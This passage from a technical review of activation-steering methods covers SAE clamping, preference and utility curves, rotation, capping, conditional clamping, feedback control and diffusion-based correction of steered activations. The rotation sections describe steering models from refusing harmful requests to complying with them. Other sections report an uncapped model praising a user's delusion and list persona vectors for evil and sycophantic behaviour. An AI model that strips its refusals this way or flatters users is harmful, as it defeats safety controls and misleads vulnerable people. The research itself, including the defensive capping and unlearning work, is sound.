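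Useful coefficients varied widely between features too. A general coffee feature at layer 18 worked at a coefficient of 2, one for regret and mourning at layer 17 needed 10, and features for lists and for hypothetical phrases such as "would have" were used at 15. A single safe range, like the one reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, would not have suited all these features. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. These results are individual examples, so they show that such fragility exists but not how common it is.

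It is uncertain what these coefficients mean, because the paper describes them both as multiplying the feature's existing output and as multiplying the feature's vector directly. The second description fits the results better. Nothing in "My favorite drink is" mentions coffee, so the coffee feature was probably off, and multiplying its output would have had no effect. If the second description is right and the vector has length one, the settings of 5, 6 and 8 are about 33%, 40% and 53% of the activation norm that Louapre measured at the same layer of the instruct version. That would mean the text started to fail at about the strength that Louapre found most useful for the Eiffel Tower.

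Steering strength also needs careful tuning in much larger models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's models and tested whether the models could notice and name them. *Introspection or entropy?*, a reply to that work, puts the success rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with lower rates at other settings. Because these trials measured whether the models noticed a concept, they don't settle Louapre's question of whether larger models can write coherently under stronger steering.

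### Separating preference from utility

A judging model grades only the text the steered model wrote. Once that text becomes incoherent, the concept score is low whether or not steering still favours the concept. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the steered model two prepared answers and measuring the probability it assigns to each. For the prompt "Write a short review for this restaurant", one answer might praise the food and the other criticise it. If the aim is to make reviews more positive, the praise is the positive answer $A_+$ and the criticism is the negative answer $A_-$.

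They assume that the probability of each answer is a product. The first factor, $u$, is the probability that the model produces a valid review at all, and is the same for both answers. The second is the probability that a valid review is positive, $\pi$, or negative, $1-\pi$:

$$P(A_+) = u\,\pi, \qquad P(A_-) = u\,(1-\pi).$$

The loss of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so $P(A_+) = e^{-\ell_+}$ and $P(A_-) = e^{-\ell_-}$. Dividing one equation by the other removes $u$ and gives the preference log-odds:

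$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \ell_- - \ell_+.$$

Adding the equations removes $\pi$, since $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ sum to one. This leaves $u = e^{-\ell_+} + e^{-\ell_-}$, and the utility log-odds are

$$\log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

The first measure is positive when the model gives the positive answer a higher probability than the negative one, and the second rises with the total probability of the pair. The losses below are made up and are averages per token.

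| Steering | Loss of positive answer | Loss of negative answer | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Moderate | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Strong | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Moderate steering reverses which of the two answers is more likely, without reducing utility. Strong steering makes both answers very unlikely, but the positive one is still the more likely of the two. A judge reading the garbled output would have missed this.

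Utility in this sense is narrower than the word suggests. A perfectly good review that differs from both prepared answers counts against it. The measurement also feeds the model the correct earlier words at every position, so its own mistakes can't accumulate. That leaves out the feedback that turns a slightly disturbed model into one that repeats itself, and probably makes the decline look gentler than it would in free writing. (Averaging the losses per token, which Xu and colleagues allow when answers differ in length, can also break the formula. If both averages are below about 0.69, $u$ comes out greater than one.)

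### The validity factor

To explain how the two quantities change, Xu and colleagues use the manifold $M_l$ that they assume exists at each layer. They assign every activation a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can decode it and never increases with distance from $M_l$. If steering adds a vector multiplied by $m$, $D(m)$ is the average validity of the steered activations over ordinary inputs.

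Preference has two ingredients. The push moves the activation along a direction that the model uses to tell positive from negative, which should change the log-odds in proportion to $m$. Leaving the manifold weakens whatever the later layers can read from the activation. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of steering, $\beta$ is the preference already present in the activation, and $b$ is what remains when validity reaches zero. For utility, the researchers assume that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction that matters for writing a valid answer. Steering then has no direct effect on utility, and only the decay is left:

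$$\text{utility} = \beta_u\,D(m) + b_u.$$

The shape of $D$ is still open at this point. Xu and colleagues choose a rational quadratic, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Validity is highest at $m_0$, where the line of steered activations is assumed to meet the manifold. A larger $L$ makes validity fall more slowly, and $p$ sets how quickly it falls far from $m_0$. All three parameters can have different values for positive and negative steering, because models often respond more to steering in one direction than in the other.

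An example with $m_0 = 0$, $L = 100$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = b = 0$ illustrates the formula.

| $m$ | $D$ with $p = \tfrac12$ | Preference | $D$ with $p = 1$ | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 9.8 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

When $m$ is near zero, in the linear region, validity is almost 1 and preference grows in a nearly straight line. As $m$ approaches $\sqrt{L}$, which is 10 here, the decay in validity starts to slow this growth, and the curve bends in a transitional region. At larger $m$ the curve flattens, in what the researchers call the convergence region. With $p = \tfrac12$, the decay exactly offsets the continued growth of $\alpha m$, so preference levels off near its highest value. With $p = 1$, the decay outpaces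 that growth, so preference peaks at $m = 10$ and then falls back towards $b$. With $p$ below $\tfrac12$, preference would keep rising forever. Utility has no growing term to offset the decay, so it falls to its floor in every case.

Xu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on test sets for psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They applied steering vectors and changes to the model's weights, each multiplied by a factor $m$. For every method, preference typically rose almost linearly with $m$, then bent and levelled off, while utility peaked near $m = 0$, declined and then stabilised.

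The formulas fitted closely, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. For steering vectors, $R^2$ ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

### What a good fit can show

The researchers did not measure how far each steered activation was from the manifold, in either their main experiments or their appendices. They inferred validity from the same log-odds that validity is meant to explain, and chose the values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ that made the curve match. A close fit would be strong evidence if measured distances had predicted the decline.

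The curve is also very flexible. $D$ has three adjustable numbers on each side of zero. Including these, the preference formula has nine and the utility formula has eight, enough to match almost any smooth rise or fall that flattens out. The formulas also use separate validity factors for preference and utility. If the same distance from the same manifold caused both declines, one factor should fit both curves, which would be a much harder test to pass.

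In an appendix, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to training examples and applied them unchanged to test examples, which is a better test than fitting alone. For steering vectors on the AxBench concepts, the curves predicted utility very well, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99, and preference less well, at 0.65 to 0.80. For some of the weight changes the predictions failed, with $R^2$ as low as −12.03. A negative $R^2$ means that guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. Utility therefore declines with the strength of a vector in a regular way that carries over to new examples from the same test set. This helps in choosing a strength, whatever the cause of the pattern.

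Normalisation is one possible cause that involves no manifold at all. After a perpendicular push of length $m$, it shrinks the original contents of an activation $x$ by the factor

$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 + m^2}} = \left(1 + \frac{m^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

This equals the validity factor with $m_0 = 0$, $L = \lVert x \rVert^2$ and $p = \tfrac12$. If the later layers compute preference and utility from the normalised activation with linear formulas, both equations of Xu and colleagues follow, including the linear region and the plateau. The $p = \tfrac12$ columns in the table show what normalisation alone would do to an activation of length 10.

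Real networks are not linear after the first normalisation, so this explanation is also incomplete. But it shows that the shape of the curves isn't evidence for the manifold explanation over a simpler one. The fitted values of $p$ and $L$ might help distinguish the two. If $p$ were usually close to $\tfrac12$ and $L$ close to the squared activation norm, normalisation would be the better explanation. If utility fell much faster than that, there would have to be another cause, and leaving the manifold would be a natural candidate.

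Utility was sometimes slightly higher with a little steering than with none, which fits the manifold account badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold", but they define that manifold by where unsteered activations fall. If moving away from a natural activation can improve utility, then either validity depends on something besides distance from natural activations, or the measured utility includes effects other than validity.

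### A training loss built on the model

Xu and colleagues turned the analysis into a way of training steering vectors, which they call SPLIT. It minimises

$$\lambda_+ \ell_+ + \lambda_- \ell_- + \gamma \max\big(0,\; \theta - (\ell_- - \ell_+)\big).$$

The first two terms keep both prepared answers probable, which protects utility. The last term increases the preference log-odds until they reach a target $\theta$ and then switches off, so it does not push the preference any further. The weights $\lambda_+$, $\lambda_-$ and $\gamma$ balance the terms.

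The researchers compared SPLIT with ordinary fine-tuning on the positive answers and with RePS, an earlier objective that also learns from preferences. The table shows the harmonic means on the ten AxBench concepts. LoRA trains a small correction to a weight matrix instead of training a vector.

| Method | Gemma, vector | Gemma, LoRA | Gemma, weights | Qwen, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
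| RePS | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Fine-tuning on positive answers | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Difference of means | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

For vectors on Gemma, SPLIT clearly beats the difference of means and scores 0.09 higher than RePS. The test set had eight items for each of ten concepts, so that lead is equivalent to about four of the 80 answers scoring 2 instead of 0. SPLIT and RePS score about the same on Qwen, and RePS scores slightly higher for both kinds of weight change on Gemma.

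These scores are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who reported 0.32 for the difference-of-means method at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Xu and colleagues used fewer concepts, different prompts and a different judging model. Even without steering, Gemma scored 0.50 in their test, about three times the average for SAE features in the original benchmark.

The gap between 1.06 and 1.65 shows that strength is only part of the problem, since both methods add a vector at the same layer and the trained vector gives much better answers. But SPLIT's loss doesn't penalize distance from natural activations, so training may have found either a vector that keeps activations closer to natural ones or one that moves them just as far in a direction that disturbs the later layers less. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

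## Limiting how far, and when, a state is pushed

Several methods for limiting the damage from steering don't require a model of the manifold. Some fix the length of the steered activation or keep a feature within its usual range. Others steer only at certain tokens or layers, or set the steering strength based on a measured error. Researchers have tested most of them with difference-of-means vectors, but the same formulas work for the decoder direction of an SAE feature.

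### Restoring the original length

The easiest correction is to steer as usual and then rescale the result to the activation's original length:

$$x' = \lVert x \rVert\, \frac{x + c\,d}{\lVert x + c\,d \rVert}.$$

For example, a feature that is off might be clamped to 48 when its decoder direction is at right angles to an activation of length 15.

| | Length | Original part | Feature part | Turned by |
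|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0° |
| After the clamp | 50.3 | 15 | 48 | 73° |
| After rescaling | 15 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 73° |

Restoring an activation's length to normal doesn't put it back on the manifold. The activation now points only about 17 degrees away from the feature's decoder direction, and its component along that direction, 14.3, is still three times the highest strength that the Eiffel Tower feature reached on real text.

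Rescaling only gives later layers' outputs more influence, because normalisation keeps the next layer's input the same either way. An output of length 5, at right angles to the stream, turns the unscaled activation by 6 degrees and the rescaled one by 18. The larger turn helps if the output corrects the push and hurts if it adds to the damage.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared plain addition with addition followed by rescaling, tuning both to the same average alignment with the concept. The two methods gave very similar task results and perplexity at most strengths. However, they steered three-quarters of the way through each model, so few layers remained for a difference to build up. Rescaling may therefore matter more in the middle layers.

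In another comparison, they chose the strength separately for each token so that every activation ended at the same angle to the concept. At high strengths, rescaling activations to their original length gave much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than leaving them longer. Without rescaling, an activation that starts at right angles to the concept becomes 40% longer at their strongest setting. The worse results from rescaling are hard to reconcile with the first comparison, since the two methods differ only in length in both cases.

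They also kept an activation's length and its alignment with the concept fixed while turning the rest of it towards other directions. As the angle grew, perplexity rose and MMLU accuracy generally fell. Turning towards the main components of natural variation did more harm than turning towards random directions. Some of that harm probably comes from replacing the activation's content rather than from leaving the manifold, but a check of length and concept strength would miss the harm in both cases.

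Limiting the size of the push is more useful than correcting the result afterwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the push as a fraction of the norm of each token's activation, and tested fractions from 0 to 1. Within that range, a push at right angles to the activation turns it by at most 45 degrees.

### Rotating within a plane

Adding a vector and then rescaling amounts to rotating the activation towards the feature, by 73 degrees in the example. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate it within a fixed plane instead. One axis of the plane, $b_1$, is the feature direction. To get the other, they compute a difference-of-means vector at every layer, find the main direction in which these vectors vary, and keep the part of it at right angles to $b_1$. If $p$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies in the plane, steering to an angle $\theta$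 gives

$$h' = h - p + \lVert p \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2).$$

The formula replaces $p$ with another vector of the same length in the same plane and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This preserves the activation's total length and, unlike a clamp, limits how far the activation can be pushed. If an activation of length 15 has a part of length 5 in the plane and a remainder of length 14.1, the feature can never exceed 5, and the activation moves by at most 10 and turns by at most 39 degrees.

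The limit also makes the choice of plane important. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part of a length-15 vector that lies in a random plane is typically only about 0.3 long, so rotating it changes the vector very little. Vu and Nguyen found that rotating in random planes had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models.

Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation to the normalised input of every attention and MLP layer, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As they moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10 degrees, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. The larger models wrote coherent text at every angle, but the two 3B models often became incoherent over a wide range of angles. Some replies to English prompts contained refusal phrases in other languages, mostly Chinese in Qwen's case. They suspect that in small models several features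 share the plane of rotation, so that rotating one disturbs the others.

A single target angle also removes the differences between tokens within the plane, much as a clamp removes the differences in one feature. Vu and Nguyen therefore added a mask that limits rotation to activations already pointing towards the feature ($h \cdot b_1 > 0$). With the mask, perplexity was lower and closer to that of the unsteered model. Accuracy on small versions of six benchmarks mostly held steady, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where it fell at target angles between about 160 and 280 degrees.

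In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) instead rotate activations only at layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the feature direction. They tested each method at the angle that made the model comply most often with harmful requests. These are the percentages of 100 school maths problems solved at that angle.

| Model | No steering | Rotation at every layer | With the mask | Selected layers |
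|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 64 | 88 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 0 | 8 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 0 | 93 | 93 |

With only 100 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but the collapses are unmistakable. In Gemma-2-2B, 82% of four-word sequences were also repeats when rotating at every layer, compared with 2% when rotating only at selected layers.

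Dang and Ngo say Vu and Nguyen's formula causes these collapses by changing an activation's length. Their proof shows only that the formula can change an activation when the target angle is zero. It doesn't show that the length changes, and the formula above preserves length. If their code matches the formula, then a method that keeps every activation at its normal length reduced a model from 93% to 0%. The choice of layers is a more likely reason for the improvement.

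Aparin and Gaintseva found a similar problem when they rotated every token's activation by the same angle. At high strengths, this gave much higher perplexity than adding a fixed vector and rescaling. The first token may be part of the reason, because in Llama and Qwen models its activation is far longer than those of other tokens. Adding a fixed vector therefore barely turns it, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other token's activation.

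*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets a separate target for each token, proportional to how strongly its activation already aligns with the steering direction. This avoids the large rotations that a common target would cause at tokens unrelated to the concept.

### Capping a direction inside its natural range

A cap changes an activation only if it leaves a range observed on real text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used one to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character. They had models play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model behaving normally, minus the average over all the roles. If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length one, the cap is

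$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 7 and an activation's component along $v$ is 4, the formula adds $3v$ and brings the component up to 7. If the component is 9, nothing changes. Replacing min with max turns this lower limit into an upper one.

To set $\tau$, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 answers from each model, some in its normal character and some in other roles. They tried setting $\tau$ at four percentiles of the components along the axis. The 25th gave the best trade-off and was close to the average for the model's normal answers. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

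The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the true results may be slightly worse. They then replayed conversations in which the models had drifted. In one, a user was becoming convinced that they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. The uncapped Qwen called the user a pioneer, while the capped one hedged and no longer encouraged the delusion.

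The method suits this task because the goal is a state that the model normally occupies. It would not have produced Golden Gate Claude. In the Eiffel Tower Llama, coefficients below 5, roughly the feature's natural maximum, had almost no effect on the output. Capping the feature at that maximum would have prevented both the gibberish and the steering.

The natural range also depends on the text used to measure it, and Lu and colleagues measured it in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used machine-translated prompts to measure where Qwen's normal answers lie in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the English threshold. The cap would therefore move the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, generally furthest in those with little text on the web.

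The direction also varies by language. An axis computed from Spanish answers had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the English one, but the Swahili axis had only 0.38. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the capped model in these languages, so it is unknown whether the cap would make its answers worse. It could make some of them safer, since the same study found that adding the English axis made harmful answers less common across nine languages. But activations that are normal for Swahili would count as abnormal, and the cap would shift them towards an English average.

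### Clamping only when a trigger is present

A conditional clamp leaves the model alone until the text calls for steering. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used one to stop the small model Gemma-2-2B from answering questions about biological weapons. They looked for SAE features at layer 7 that were often active in texts about dangerous biology and almost never in texts about safe biology. These features act as triggers. If any of them exceeds a small threshold $t$, the method clamps another feature, $r$, to a constant:

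$$x' = \begin{cases} x + (c - f_r)\,d_r & \text{if a trigger feature exceeds } t, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the most effective version, ten triggers controlled a feature that had been automatically labeled as related to refusal, and $c$ was −500. A simpler version directly clamped five trigger features to −300 whenever they were active. The comparison method was RMU, which retrains the model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing scores 25%.

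| Method | Dangerous biology | Harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| Trigger features clamped to −300 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal feature clamped to −500 | 27.2 | 53.5 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |

With the refusal feature, the model kept 88% of its accuracy above guessing on harmless subjects, compared with all of it with RMU, so Khoriaty and colleagues' description of the harmless knowledge as retained is only partly true. If the method leaves untriggered text unchanged, the loss must come from false alarms. Most of the harmless questions were on subjects such as history and geography, where false alarms should be rare, so questions about ordinary microbiology would be a harder test.

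The clamp is as extreme as any in this field, and pushing a refusal feature to a large negative value is a strange way to make a model refuse. When the researchers attacked the model with computer-generated text designed to extract an answer, it produced gibberish. The near-chance score on dangerous biology may therefore come from the kind of breakdown that other methods try to avoid. The trigger confines the damage to certain texts, which is acceptable when the aim is to prevent an answer. If the aim were to make a model write well about a bridge, the trigger would only determine which answers became incoherent.

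A trigger can also scale the push instead of switching it on and off. *PIXEL* (2025) describes several methods that do this. One sets the strength from the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, and another uses an extra network to set the strength at every token. These methods depend on the classifier just as a conditional clamp depends on its triggers.

### Setting the strength by feedback

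A fixed coefficient takes no account of how well the steering is working. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapt a standard method from engineering, the PID controller, which sets a correction from the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change. At layer $k$, the error $e_k$ is the average activation on texts with the desired property minus the average on texts without it, after steering at the earlier layers. With fixed weights $a$, $b$ and $g$ for the three parts, the steering vector is

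$$a\,e_k + b\,(e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{k-1}) + g\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 10, 6 and 4 along one direction, and $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and $g = 0.05$. The vector at the third layer has length $4 + 1.6 - 0.1 = 5.5$, compared with 4 for a method that uses only the current error. The sum of past errors strengthens the push if earlier layers didn't correct enough. The last term weakens it while the error is shrinking, to avoid overshooting the target.

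Nguyen and colleagues apply feedback from layer to layer, using averages over a dataset. They compute the vectors in advance, so nothing adjusts the strength of the push as the model writes, even if an answer starts to repeat itself.

The method was tested on reducing toxic language, with 1,000 prompts and ten runs per model. The closest comparison is with a version of the same procedure that uses only the current error.

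| Model and method | Toxic answers (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no steering | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Current error only | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Full controller | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, no steering | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Current error only | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Full controller | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

The full controller reduced toxicity more than the simpler method did in both models. On the other two measures, it was slightly worse in Gemma and slightly better in Llama, but these differences were about as large as the variation between runs. The results suggest that the controller reaches a target more exactly, but they don't show that it protects the model's other abilities.

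*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses feedback during a task to control robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Earlier work set selected neurons to a constant, which often made the robot fail at its task because the constant didn't change with the situation. At every step, the new method measures the difference between the current value and a target (twice the initial height, in one experiment) and recalculates a separate strength for each neuron.

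Height is easy to measure at every moment. A controller for text would need to keep measuring how much an unfinished answer concerns the Eiffel Tower, and preferably also how well it reads. Without the second measurement, the controller might push harder when the first one falls, even if it is falling because the text is breaking down, as in the Eiffel Tower Llama.

### What each method prevents

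The table compares the methods by the ways a clamp can take activations off the manifold. "Feedback" refers to the layer-by-layer version for language models.

| Problem | Rescaling | Rotation in a fixed plane | Cap | Trigger | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal length | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Feature outside its range | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Feature active in the wrong context | No | Only with a mask | No | Yes, if the trigger is accurate | No |
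| Related features missing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Straight push away from a curved region | No | No | Only by keeping the push short | No | No |
| Same signal at every token | No | Only with a mask | Partly | Mostly | No |

Rotation is marked only "partly" for the feature's range because it limits the feature's value to the length of the activation's projection onto the plane, which may still be more than the feature ever reaches on real text. Feedback gets the same mark because it steers toward an average of natural activations, so the push should shrink as the steered average approaches that target. But an average can be unlike any natural activation, just as the centre of a circle is not on the circle.

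These methods all control how far or when to push in directions that someone has already chosen, so none of them adds the related features that are missing. A better choice of direction can help. A difference of means between texts about the Eiffel Tower and other texts would include Paris, towers and tourism to the extent that they occur together, whereas a single decoder direction includes only what the SAE assigned to that feature. But the difference of means would add the same mixture of features for every prompt, and a sentence about the tower's steel needs different related features from one about its restaurants.

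## Returning steered states to the manifold with a generative model

A generative model learns from examples which activations are natural and can replace a steered activation with a similar but more natural one. It needs no rule about length, angle or range. In principle, it could also supply the related features that usually accompany a clamped one, which none of the simpler methods do. Luo and colleagues call their version a Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

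### Learning the distribution

GLP is a diffusion model of the residual stream at one layer. To train it, Luo and colleagues ran web pages through a language model and collected one billion activations from the middle layer, which is layer 15 in Llama 8B. They standardised each entry of the activations to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. During training, they mix each activation $z_0$ with a vector $\epsilon$ of random noise:

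$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the original activation, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. A network called the denoiser receives the mixture and the value of $t$, and predicts the difference $\epsilon - z_0$. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, $\hat u$:

$$\lVert \hat u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0) \rVert^2.$$

Many activations could have produced the same mixture with different noise, so the mixture doesn't determine the answer. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. To get close to this average, the denoiser has to learn which activations are common.

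Generating an activation reverses the process. It starts from noise at $t = 1$ and moves to zero in small steps, each from $t$ to a slightly smaller $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u\,(t' - t).$$

If one entry of the mixture is 0.90 at $t = 0.5$ and the denoiser predicts a difference of −0.4, a step to $t' = 0.4$ changes the entry to $0.90 + (-0.4)(-0.1) = 0.94$.

### Correcting a steered activation

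Starting from pure noise would produce a natural activation with no connection to the prompt. To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues start halfway instead:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise the result.
3. Mix it with an equal share of noise, so that $t = 0.5$.
4. Denoise it over 20 noise levels, from 0.5 down to 0.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the result to the next layer.

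The idea comes from SDEdit, a method that makes a crudely edited image look realistic by adding some noise and then removing it.

A simplified case shows why this can remove artefacts without removing the concept. Although each entry has a standard deviation of one, the entries vary together, so activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose they follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ along one direction. A perfect denoiser starting at $t$ would then keep this fraction of any push along that direction:

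$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 s^2 + t^2}}.$$

| Share of noise | $s = 3$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% | 71% | 10% |
| 90% | 32% | 11% | 1% |

Half noise keeps almost all of a push along a direction of large natural variation and removes most of a push along a direction of little variation. Much less noise would leave more of the artefact, and much more would also remove the concept. Along the direction with $s = 1$, the correction also reduces the activation's original value to 71% and adds random variation to make up the difference.

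Under the bell-curve assumption, the correction shortens every push by the same fraction, so if $s = 3$, a push that is ten times too long would still be almost ten times too long. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, and a trained denoiser may shorten extreme pushes by a larger fraction. But a very long push gives the denoiser an input unlike those it was trained on, so its output may be unreliable for the same reason as the language model's.

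Second, a rare concept may contribute little to the variation in activations. The Eiffel Tower feature in Louapre's experiment was active on only 0.007% of tokens, so a denoiser that assumed activations follow a bell curve might remove it as an artefact. But a billion activations would include about 70,000 with the feature active, perhaps enough for a neural network to learn them as a separate group.

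### Checking the model

People can't judge a generated activation by looking at it, as they can an image. Luo and colleagues therefore compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. If the two sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the usual formula is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

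where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 4 are therefore $1 + 4 = 5$ apart.

Even two samples of real activations differ slightly by chance, which sets a floor for the distance.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
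|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The SAEs had an advantage in this comparison because they started from real activations, while GLP started from noise. GLP was still closer in both models. Its distance above the floor was less than a fifth of the SAE's in Llama 1B, but about three-quarters of the SAE's in Llama 8B.

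Luo and colleagues describe the Llama 8B samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, partly because the two sets overlap when plotted along their two main components. But the SAE reconstructions look just as realistic in that plot, so the overlap is weak evidence.

The Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances. Finlayson and colleagues matched artificial activations to real ones in both, so the distance between the two sets should be near the minimum. Yet the artificial activations' change in length was enough to distinguish them from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at the best layer of each of three models. A generator could therefore have a very low Fréchet distance and still produce activations that the language model processes abnormally.

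Luo and colleagues also applied the correction to unsteered activations and measured how much it increased the language model's loss when predicting text. In Llama 8B, the loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, perplexity rose by about 5% and 22%. The same GLP raised the loss of the instruction-tuned version by 0.086, although the GLP was trained only on data from the base version.

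Ordinary clamping adds the SAE error back, so the SAE's 22% doesn't apply to it. GLP's 5% does apply to steering, because the correction changes every activation that passes through it, including undamaged ones.

### Steering tests

Luo and colleagues tested the correction with three kinds of steering vector. They chose 500 SAE features at random from a dictionary for Llama 8B, added each feature's decoder direction at ten strengths, and generated five answers per feature. A judging model scored concept and fluency on AxBench's scales from 0 to 2. For personas, they used difference-of-means vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in the instruction-tuned model. For sentiment, they steered continuations of neutral sentence openings.

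In all three tests, the correction improved fluency at the same concept score. The comparison has to hold the concept score fixed because a correction that only weakened the steering would also improve fluency, but it would lower the concept score. The table shows how strongly they could steer at roughly equal fluency in the settings they chose for examples. The first and last rows give strength as a fraction of the average activation norm, and the persona row gives a raw coefficient.

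| Vector | Strength without GLP | Strength with GLP | Fluency without and with GLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 out of 100 for both |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | Average loss of 2.6 for both |

One example from the sentiment test begins with "I'm still". Without the correction, the steered model generated a sentence about making a new website, then text about "looking for a new website". With the correction, it generated text about reading a book, including "It's a great book and I highly recommend it."

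In another example, the government announced plans to build a new "1,000,000", with the zeros continuing to the end of the output. The corrected version described a railway line 1,000 km long. The sentence makes sense again, though it isn't noticeably positive.

That test measured fluency by the language model's own loss on the text, which detects repetition poorly because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Texts with equal loss can therefore differ in quality, and the test may understate the benefit. The tests that used a judging model don't have this problem.

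The correction helped most when the push was at least as long as the activation. The benefit also grew with the computation used to train GLP. For Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the diffusion loss followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Steering scores improved as the loss fell. According to the formula, halving the gap between the loss and its minimum of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor, so a run 60 times as long would take about 11 months on the same hardware.

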